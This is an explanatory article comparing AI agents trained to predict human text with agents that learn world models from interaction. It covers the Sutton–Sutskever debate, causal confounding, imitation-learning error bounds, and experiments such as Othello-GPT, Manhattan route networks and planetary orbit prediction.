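# Learning world models from interaction and predicting human text: two ways to train AI agents

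## Two training signals and the dispute between them

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions and gets a response from whatever it acts on. Chess programs, robot controllers and coding assistants that run their own commands are examples. Designers train agents on two main kinds of data. One is text written by people, which a neural network learns to predict piece by piece. The other is the agent's own actions and their results, which the network also learns from. Many current agents use both. They begin as *language models*, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and then practise on tasks.

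Researchers disagree about how much an AI system can learn from human text. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, and his former student David Silver, known for the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, hold that an agent learns about its world by acting in it and observing what happens. Others reply that a network must learn a good deal about the world to predict so much human writing so well, or that text is at least the best place to start.

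### The agent and its environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on *reinforcement learning*, describes a loop that researchers use for both chess programs and robots. Reinforcement learning means learning to choose actions that increase reward, by trying them and seeing the results. At each time step t, the agent receives the *state* Sₜ, a description of the present situation, and picks an *action* Aₜ. One step later, the *environment*, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a number called the *reward*, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The agent then chooses again, producing the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which can mean accepting less now.

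Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward, even when the agent knows exactly how it works.

The function P(s′|s, a) describes how the environment behaves. It gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one. The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it waits for someone to bring a can, the battery is certain to stay high. An agent that does not know these probabilities in advance must estimate them.

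The definition requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. Few agents receive that much information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore uses a version of the loop in which the true state is hidden and the agent receives only an *observation*, a partial reading of the state. The agent has to work from its history of all observations and actions so far.

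Suppose an agent has to repair a small program using a computer terminal, a text window in which a user types commands and the machine prints results. The agent's actions are commands. The state is the whole condition of the machine, including its files, running processes and installed packages. The observation is the text that appears after each command, and it can leave out nearly all of the state. For example, a command that deletes a file usually prints nothing. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, ran automatic tests at the end of each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not. Each attempt lasted at most 16 turns. The full record of one attempt, with commands and replies in order, is called a *rollout*.

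Most commands have only one possible result given the complete state of the machine. The agent needs probabilities mainly because much of that state is hidden from it.

### How a language model is made

Training starts with *next-token prediction*. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The network receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 90 percent gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program makes small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. It repeats this over an enormous body of mostly human writing, including manuals, forum posts and terminal sessions that people pasted into them. The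 network's guesses have no effect on what comes next, because the text already exists.

Developers then usually fine-tune the network, with the same loss, on examples of the desired behaviour. For an agent, these are records of a person or another model doing the task well. In this stage, called *imitation learning*, the network learns to choose the action that the demonstrator chose in the same situation. One of the starting models in the experiments of Shrivastava and colleagues had learned from about 15,000 terminal demonstrations, all produced by another language model, GLM-4.6.

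Reinforcement learning comes last. The reward can come from people who compare the model's answers, or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a common method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, 16 in their experiments, and the program compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group. Training then makes the commands in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same credit or blame. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the group. This matters a great deal when fewer than 15 percent of attempts succeed, as often happened with one of their smaller models.

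Under this standard method, the terminal's replies are part of the model's input and influence its next command, but the loss does not include them. An agent can therefore spend thousands of hours using a live terminal without being trained to predict what the terminal will print. It learns which commands tend to earn reward, but it may not learn what those commands do.

### What each learner predicts

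Compare, then, a learner that reads transcripts of experts with one that types commands itself and learns to predict the replies.

| | Learner reading expert transcripts | Learner typing its own commands |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The task and the session so far | The session so far and the command it has just typed |
| Prediction | The expert's next command | The terminal's reply |
| In symbols | π(aₜ \| hₜ, g) | p(oₜ₊₁ \| hₜ, aₜ) |
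| Source of the correct answer | A finished record | The machine, once the command has run |

Here h is the history, g the task, a an action and o an observation. The *policy* π maps the agent's situation to an action. The function p in the right-hand column is the counterpart of P(s′|s, a) for an agent that cannot see the whole state.

Suppose a program stops because a package is missing. In a transcript, an expert installed the package, but the neural network predicting the transcript gave most of its probability to opening the source code. Training moves the network toward the install command because the expert typed it. This step doesn't measure whether opening the source code would also have worked. A learner that runs commands itself types the install command and predicts a success message. The terminal prints an error instead because the machine has no network connection, and training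 moves the prediction toward that error. This teaches the learner something about its machine that no transcript from another machine could contain. The learner can also earn a reward when the tests pass, which it uses to decide which commands to prefer.

The contrast is less clean in practice. A transcript of a terminal session contains the replies as well as the commands, and a language model in its first stage of training learns to predict both. Zhu makes the point with a line of probability theory. The probability of an action together with the observation that follows it is the product of the two functions in the table:

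p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

Next-token prediction over a full record of commands and replies trains both factors at once, in one network, so a text predictor trained this way does have to predict results. But its transcripts show only what happened after commands that somebody else chose, and it cannot try a different command to see the result.

### Two meanings of "world model"

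Much of the dispute involves the term "world model", which people use for two different things. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research under that name and divides it into work on internal representation and work on predicting the future.

In the predictive sense, a world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. A more exact name is *transition model*. A transition model of the terminal would predict that a program will crash if someone deletes its settings file and then starts the program. Anyone can check this prediction by running the commands.

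In the representational sense, a world model is whatever inside a network tracks the current facts, such as which files exist or which folder the session is in. Researchers check for one by looking for patterns in the network's internal activity that change when the facts change. A network could pass this check after learning only to predict experts' commands, since the right command often depends on the current folder. Passing would not show that the network can predict the result of a command no expert would type.

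The two senses overlap. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that to predict terminal output well, a network must keep track of things the output does not show, such as which files a command created. But success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for choosing actions if it loses track of hidden facts or of what causes what. The team treats understanding the present situation as the main purpose of a world model and prediction as a means to it. Zhu's definition covers both senses.

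Sutton uses the word "model" narrowly. Hu (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton, at a conference in July 2026, said he keeps the word for the transition model and considers it a misuse to call a bare neural network a model. He also objected to treating a transition model as a low-level physics simulator. He said it should answer questions such as whether he would be happy if he took a certain job.

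A language model can meet the narrow definition of a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction so far and the agent's current action. Such a model is trained to act as a transition model, and the paper's seven domains include the terminal. Sutton's complaint is about language models trained in the ordinary way on human text.

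### Where the dispute came from

The argument took its present form in April 2025, when Silver and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book, that AI was entering a new era. They described an era of simulation, in which reinforcement learning mastered games with clear rules and scores, followed by an era of human data, in which language models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They predicted that agents in the era of experience would have both breadth and this ability, and that data from interaction would eventually far exceed human data. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human-made proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

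They made four proposals for agents of this kind:

- Agents should live in long streams of experience, where what they learn carries over for months or years. Most language models at the time dealt in short conversations and kept little from one to the next.
- Their actions and observations should connect them to the environment directly, through running code, sensors or laboratory instruments, as well as through conversation with people.
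- Their rewards should be *grounded*, meaning that they measure what an action led to. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was good supplies a grounded reward, whereas an expert who rates the recipe before anyone bakes it does not. Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme in which users steer the choice of such signals.
- They should plan by predicting the consequences of their own actions, rewards included, and should not be confined to reasoning in the manner of the people whose text they learned from.

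Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. So they did not treat experience and human data as exact opposites.

A sharper version of the dispute appeared in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Richard Sutton under a headline calling language models a dead end. Patel suggested that a network able to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text must have built a model of the world. Patel's transcript, *Richard Sutton*, records Sutton's objection: "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." He argued that such a system could predict what a person would say, but not what would happen. Patel replied that predicting the next token is predicting what comes next. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response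 to it.

Sutton also objected that a language model does not keep learning when its predictions fail. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond and get a forecast. Sutton granted this but denied that the forecast was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not change if the user did something else. This objection is separate from his first, which concerned what the network learns to predict, and either problem could be fixed without fixing the other. Sutton's own agent design has a transition model that learns continually, along with a policy, a value function that estimates future reward, and a perception component that works out the present state.

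Both men have since founded companies based on their views. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder and former student, stated their objection to language models more mildly than Sutton had the year before. He said developers can do as much training in advance as they like, as long as the model keeps learning once people start using it.

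Sutton argues that predicting human text produces an imitation of people who know the world, and that an agent can gain that knowledge itself only by acting and checking the results. In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton make the somewhat different claim that human data can make AI broadly competent but probably cannot, on its own, make it superhuman in many important fields. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Patel accepts that most future learning will come from experience and thinks a language model is a sensible starting point for it. Zhu likewise expects text to supply broad knowledge and interaction to correct and refine it. The Shanghai team, which focuses on the physical world, argues that only the internet's images, videos and text are varied enough to teach a general model,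 and that robots will not gather comparable data in the foreseeable future.

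## What predicting human text teaches about actions and their results

The next-token loss for a whole text, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the sum of the losses on its tokens:

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so training adjusts the weights to make the training corpus as probable as possible. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often writers continue such a text in each way. If 70 percent of forum replies to an error message recommend reinstalling a package, the best possible network gives that recommendation a probability of 70 percent, whether or not reinstalling works. But the network also has to predict the next post, and if that post reports that the error came back, a network that has learned something about packages will predict it better.

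*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. In its formal description, every token is an action, and the environment only adds that token to the end of the text. A report that a server crashed is therefore made up of actions, just like the command that crashed it.

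### Sutton's claim and Sutskever's

Sutton claims that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. His claim rests on what counts as a correct answer. He told Patel that a prediction about the world has a correct answer because something then happens. He thinks a remark in a conversation has none, because the training data show only what somebody said in that situation and imply that the model should do the same. For Sutton, knowledge consists of statements about an agent's own stream of actions and sensations, such as what will follow if it takes a certain action. The agent can check these statements against the stream as it acts.

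Ilya Sutskever had argued the opposite two years earlier, in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said the statistics of text reflect what the world and the people in it are like. To compress those statistics, a network must work out what produced them, including the writers' thoughts and feelings. In a talk that spring, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction the way to "operationalize understanding". He also thought a good enough network could go somewhat beyond its sources. If asked what an exceptionally insightful person would do, it could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone who has never existed.

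A laboratory notebook might record "added the acid" and then "the solution turned pink". The chemist chose to add the acid but did not choose the colour, so Sutton's description of the next token as something a person decided to say fits the first entry much better than the second. To give "pink" a high probability, a network must have learned some regularity of chemistry, even if only by memorising similar notebooks. Sutskever's argument depends on the network predicting text "well enough". A network can lower its loss for a long time by using shortcuts, and he does not say how much training it takes before finding the real causes becomes the easiest way to improve, so only tests can show whether a trained model has reached that point.

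A corpus contains many examples of both actions and their results, so it trains a policy and a transition model together, as terminal transcripts do. The order of a passage also affects what the network learns. An incident report often describes the failure first and then the command that caused it, which trains the network to infer an action from its result. The learned policy blends the habits of all the corpus's contributors, skilled or not. Zhu warns that learning to produce plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions over long interactions or under unfamiliar interventions. An intervention is an action that somebody imposes from outside, replacing the process that usually chooses it.

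### Seeing an action and taking it

Even a perfect predictor with unlimited data can be wrong about the effects of an intervention. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors can see who is severely ill but don't record it. They give a drug to 90 percent of severe patients and 10 percent of mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate in both groups, from 30 to 50 percent for severe patients and from 80 to 90 percent for mild ones.

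| | Received the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not receive it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe patients | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| 500 mild patients | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All, as the records show them | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

A network that learns from the records has access only to the bottom row. It correctly predicts that 54 percent of treated patients and 75 percent of untreated patients recover. Someone who used these predictions to choose a treatment would withhold the drug. Yet 70 percent of all patients would recover if everyone got the drug (250 severe and 450 mild), compared with 55 percent if no one did (150 severe and 400 mild).

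The two pairs of figures answer different questions, which statisticians write as follows:

P(recovery | drug) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity | drug)

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

Both sums run over severe and mild cases. The first formula describes patients whom a doctor chose to treat, nine in ten of whom are severely ill. The "do" in the second means somebody gives the drug regardless of severity, so only half of the treated patients are severely ill. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the result.

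More records of the same kind would not help. A second hospital would have identical records if all its patients were equally ill, its doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the drug cut the recovery rate from 75 to 54 percent. Patients should get the drug in the first hospital but not in the second, and no method that uses only these records can distinguish the two.

This proves that predicting what follows an action does not, in general, reveal what the action does. A text predictor may still get the effect right, because the example depends on a hidden factor that influenced the choice, and human writing often reveals such factors. A doctor's letter might mention that she prescribed the drug because the patient was getting worse. If the records included severity, a network could learn all four recovery rates in the table, and the second formula would give the right answer.

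### When a model's own output becomes evidence

Hidden factors cause a further error once a predictor starts choosing actions itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A network learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

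When the network plays, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its training data held one. The correct probability is one half, because the network's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*.

The error can also spoil later choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. The imitator has to infer the best arm from the history of pulls and payouts. If it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the failure should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any other given arm, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator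 treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best. The pull and the failure together then double the odds in favour of arm 3. In one run the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though only five rounds paid. In two of the three published runs of this kind, it settled mainly on a wrong arm. When the imitator treated past pulls as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

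The same thing can happen in text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that has to name the author of a research paper, has no information about who it is, and produces "Maxwell". From then on, its input contains the statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. People who write such a sentence usually know who the author was, so the model gives more probability to text that agrees with it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the answer clear, but expect problems when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot gather new data.

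One way to correct the error is to train the network on the results of its own actions. A network that opens boxes at random finds a frog half the time, and training on these results moves its prediction from certainty to one half. In the hospital, an agent that gave the drug regardless of severity and learned from the results would come to predict 70 percent.

Douglas and colleagues tried this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. Some of the correct settings were the same in every game, so a network could learn them from records. The last five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. After learning from expert games, the network greatly overestimated its chance of having opened the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of the gap between predicted and actual success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but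 the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A network trained on random play, with no expert games, opened 0.05 percent. In this small experiment, the network got nearly all its skill from expert games, and training on its own games made its predictions of success more accurate.

A predictor can also choose badly because the people in its data would have played badly later. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50 percent chance of winning, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. If the training data come from random players, two thirds of the winning games start with a heart, because few players who open with a diamond go on to pick two more. A network asked to continue a winning game opens with a heart two thirds of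 the time, even though it would have picked two more diamonds after a first one. Retraining the network on its own winning games gradually fixes this, doubling the odds of opening with a diamond each time, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to an optimal policy. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and a single win-or-lose reward at the end, and it assumes that the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. They ran experiments with small networks on simple games and left full-scale language models for later work.

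### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, has argued that a system trained only on observed data can learn only associations, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* and reply that data a learner receives passively can include the results of experiments that others ran. If the hospital ran a trial and assigned the drug by coin toss, half of the treated patients would be severely ill. The report would give recovery rates of about 70 and 55 percent, and a network that learned to predict the report would learn these correct rates.

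Their own experiments concern how to discover causes in a new situation. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influence others and the connections differ from system to system. An expert program set each variable in turn, measured how the others changed, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate thousands of these demonstrations without acting itself.

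The researchers removed from the training data every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then let the network act in systems where D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, discovered the influence and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

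A text-trained model could do something similar. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. In their game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model wasn't told which property it was, but could change objects and test them before making its final choice. Its input included four worked examples in which the reward always depended on one of the same two properties. Chinchilla succeeded on games where the reward depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

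These results do not contradict the hospital calculation. A follow-up experiment confirmed that the network had to intervene in each new system and could not rely on observation alone. It had learned a method from the records, which it then applied to find the facts about each new system. The result also depends on demonstrations of sufficiently thorough experiments. Lampinen and colleagues used small systems without feedback loops, and say it is an open question whether the approach works in more complex ones.

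Much of the difference from the two-box case comes from what the expert knows. Ortega and colleagues' expert knows where the prize is before choosing, and the learner never sees that information. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts without knowing the connections and finds them through experiments whose results the learner also sees, so nothing hidden links its choices to their outcomes. Human text contains both kinds of record. A confident answer given without reasons resembles the first, and a published experiment or a long debugging thread tends to resemble the second.

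### Why an imitator's errors compound

Self-delusion can affect even a network that predicts its training data perfectly. Imitators have another problem, which starts with small mistakes in prediction. During training, an imitator sees only the situations the demonstrator got into. When it acts for itself, its mistakes can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

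*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard formula. If a learner errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error probability of 0.001, a learner that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average. If every step after its first mistake also went wrong, it would make about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second, to about 18.8.

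Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to it if the expert takes over afterwards. For a car that drifts slightly out of its lane, u is small, but if one error can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger is still a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

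*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that errors need not grow this fast when the learner imitates using the logarithmic loss, which language models use. The analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same weights at every step. Under these assumptions, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the task. In experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert did not widen as tasks got longer.

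Much therefore depends on whether the network can represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when it can't, next-token training can select a network whose error grows with the length of the text, even when a much better network of the same type exists. They also proved that every method that adds up a loss for each step has this limit in the worst case, including methods that consult the expert during training. A network may be unable to represent the expert because it is too small for the variety of text on the internet, or because it lacks information the expert had, such as how severe the patients' conditions were.

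Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, because a better learner makes fewer mistakes that could compound. But self-delusion remains no matter how good the learner gets, as long as the expert has information the learner lacks.

Language models that repair software drift in this way too. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a weaker "student" model's attempts diverged further from those of a stronger "expert" with each turn. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The researchers let the student start each task and handed over to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. Compared with training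 on ordinary expert demonstrations, this method increased the number of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Lauffer and colleagues also found that imitating the student's own attempts could make a model much worse, even when every attempt had passed the tests. Some of these attempts contained long runs of nearly identical commands, such as twenty in a row to read one file piece by piece. Imitation made all of these commands more probable, because the loss was applied to all steps alike, whether or not they fixed the bug.

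## Tests of whether text-trained models can predict what will happen

A network can in principle learn the consequences of actions from human text, but researchers have to test whether a given network has done so. The best-controlled experiments train small networks from scratch on a single kind of sequence, so the researchers know everything the networks learned from. Results from commercial language models are harder to interpret because developers also train the leading models on images and by reinforcement learning, so researchers can't attribute their successes to text prediction alone.

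### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from 20 million games, in which a program had picked legal moves at random. They never gave it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

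To test whether the network represented the board internally, they then trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 25 percent for an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

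Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the board well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler linear probe is enough if it sorts discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

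A list of moves doesn't record the colour changes that each move causes, so the network had to infer them to predict which moves could follow. This counts against a strict reading of Sutton's claim, since a network trained only to predict players' actions had learned what those actions did to the board. But these players moved at random, so the network had no human habits to imitate. When Li and colleagues trained it on about 110,000 championship games instead, 5 percent of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe misclassified about 9 percent of squares. The smaller amount of data may explain much of the difference.

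### A street map learned from taxi routes

A high share of legal predictions can be weak evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that gives every column a probability of one seventh does not track the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

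They therefore proposed two stricter checks. If two routes lead to the same place, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should accept some continuations after one but not the other. A network can pass the next-move test and still fail either check, because two different places can allow the same next turn and differ only several turns later.

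The researchers applied these checks to networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of starts and destinations.

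The researchers then drew the street map implied by the routes from the network trained on wandering. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have had to pass over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the result.

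Detours exposed the same weakness. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 6 percent.

However, a map drawn from a network's output can be wrong even when the network's internal map is good, because the network may use that map badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on wandering and found a good map. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activity. When they overwrote that position with an intersection next to the destination, the network made the right turn from there in 93 percent of 200 trials, and it never did so without the edit. They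 also activated the pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77 percent of streets. The network therefore had a fairly accurate transition model of the streets, learned entirely from records of other journeys.

The network made illegal turns because it lost track of its position. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap within a small part of the network's activity. On a long ride with the destination still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a different intersection can take over. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Situations from such rides made up about 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides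 without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

That explanation does not apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes, yet Beckmann and colleagues found only a weak map in each. The last row of the table shows their measurements, and the other rows show those of Vafa and colleagues.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered street lengths | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
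| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Score for treating two routes to the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Score for telling different places apart | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when three quarters of turns are forced detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections that a probe identifies at least 90% of the time | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |

Shortest routes don't show what lies beyond a wrong turn, but wandering covers those streets too, much as an exploring agent would. The wandering data set was also the largest, with 91 million routes against 31 million and 2.9 million, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello. The network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

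These results show more precisely than Sutton's claim where passive prediction is weak. A network can learn how a world responds to actions from a record of someone else's actions, if the record covers a wide enough range of them. Expert demonstrations often don't, and human text contains much more purposeful behaviour than aimless wandering.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict the positions of planets had also learned Newton's force law.

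Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and had it predict the force elsewhere. A program searched for the formula that best matched these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

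Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output whole Othello boards. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They suggest that next-move prediction teaches a network to group positions that allow the same moves. This grouping is enough to predict next moves, but it is not a full model of the board.

Part of the failure with orbits came from the design of the network. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network did not start out knowing which intervals were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) showed that the network never fully learned the layout of space. They gave a new network ordinary numbers as coordinates and added noise to its training input so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors.

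The amount of history then determined what the network learned. With the last 100 positions as input, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

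The network with the longer history made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law, which had no advantage on this data because every planet moved undisturbed. If a collision knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its past positions would be wrong at once, while the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues did not test such a case, but they speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism would work in situations far outside the training data.

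### From small networks to language models

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Networks trained on routes or orbits have to infer every regularity from the sequences alone, whereas a language model's training text includes maps, rule books and statements of Newton's law. The world that text describes is also much larger than Manhattan and rarely as predictable as a board game.

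The 2025 orbit study also tested three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the remaining force values without being told that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor in all five solar systems. A model can evidently be trained on many texts that state the law of gravitation and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers, though the trial was small and much stronger models have appeared since.

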